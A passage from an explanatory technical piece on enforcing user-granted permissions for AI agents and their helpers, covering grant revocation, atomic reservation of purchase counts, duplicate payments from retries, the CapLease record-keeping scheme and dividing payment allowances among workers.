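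Zhu and Wang propose that every service involved reject new actions under the old grant from a definite point onwards and account for everything it accepted earlier. In their scripted tests, an already scheduled job still went through after a cancellation, and also when only the central record showed that the grant had ended. It failed once the service itself refused the old grant. If a service offers no way to refuse the old grant, or to report what it has accepted, the user cannot tell whether the work has stopped.

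Stopping everything connected with the agent can itself cause damage. A helper may also be working for another user whose permission is still valid. Zhu and Wang let such a helper continue only if it switches to that user's permission.

### Two helpers and one purchase

Limits on the number of uses can fail when agents share them. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent delegates the job to two helpers and lets each buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but the user receives two items.

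A shared counter doesn't solve this if checking it and changing it are separate steps. Helper A reads that one purchase remains. Helper B reads the same number before A has subtracted anything, and both go ahead. The system has to reserve the purchase in a single indivisible step:

```
reserve():
    if remaining >= 1:
        remaining = remaining - 1
        return "reserved"
    return "refused"
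```

The database finishes running `reserve()` for one helper before it starts on the other's request. If A comes first, A gets the reservation and B gets a refusal. Zhang explains that the runtime in Agent libOS makes the same distinction between a preliminary check and a reservation, where only the reservation sets anything aside.

A single agent can cause the same problem by retrying. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran agents through 10,152 tasks in which the outcome of an action was unclear. The agents repeated an equivalent call in 39.8% of the tasks, and in 58% of those where the confirmation had been lost. A single-use token doesn't prevent this, because if a $500 transfer succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, the agent can ask again and the system may issue a new token for a second transfer.

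The CapLease system keeps a lasting record of the user's confirmation, the exact action and the number of uses left. A repeated request uses that record instead of creating a new permission. Each retry also carries the same identifier, so a service that recognises duplicates can return the earlier result without paying again. In the tests, this prevented every duplicate payment or other effect, but duplicates could still occur with a service that ignored the identifier. An ordinary server ledger with the same records worked equally well.

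An agent may also change its wording or arguments when it retries a call, so the software has to detect when two calls that look different would do the same thing. Rules written for each tool cut the share of equivalent calls that CapLease failed to match from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Returning an unused allowance can go wrong too. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a user permits two payments and the agent gives one to each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its own, but the reply gets lost. After a while the controlling program treats A as failed and gives its allowance to B, which makes another payment. Then A's original payment goes through, for a total of three.

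To prevent this, the system must count A's payment as used until the service confirms that it didn't go through. If the service never responds, that part of the allowance is lost, even if the money was never spent. Zhu and Wang also prove that workers who can't contact each other can't safely share the same remaining use. The controlling program therefore has to divide the allowance in advance. If there is only one item to buy, it must choose which worker may buy it before either has found a seller.
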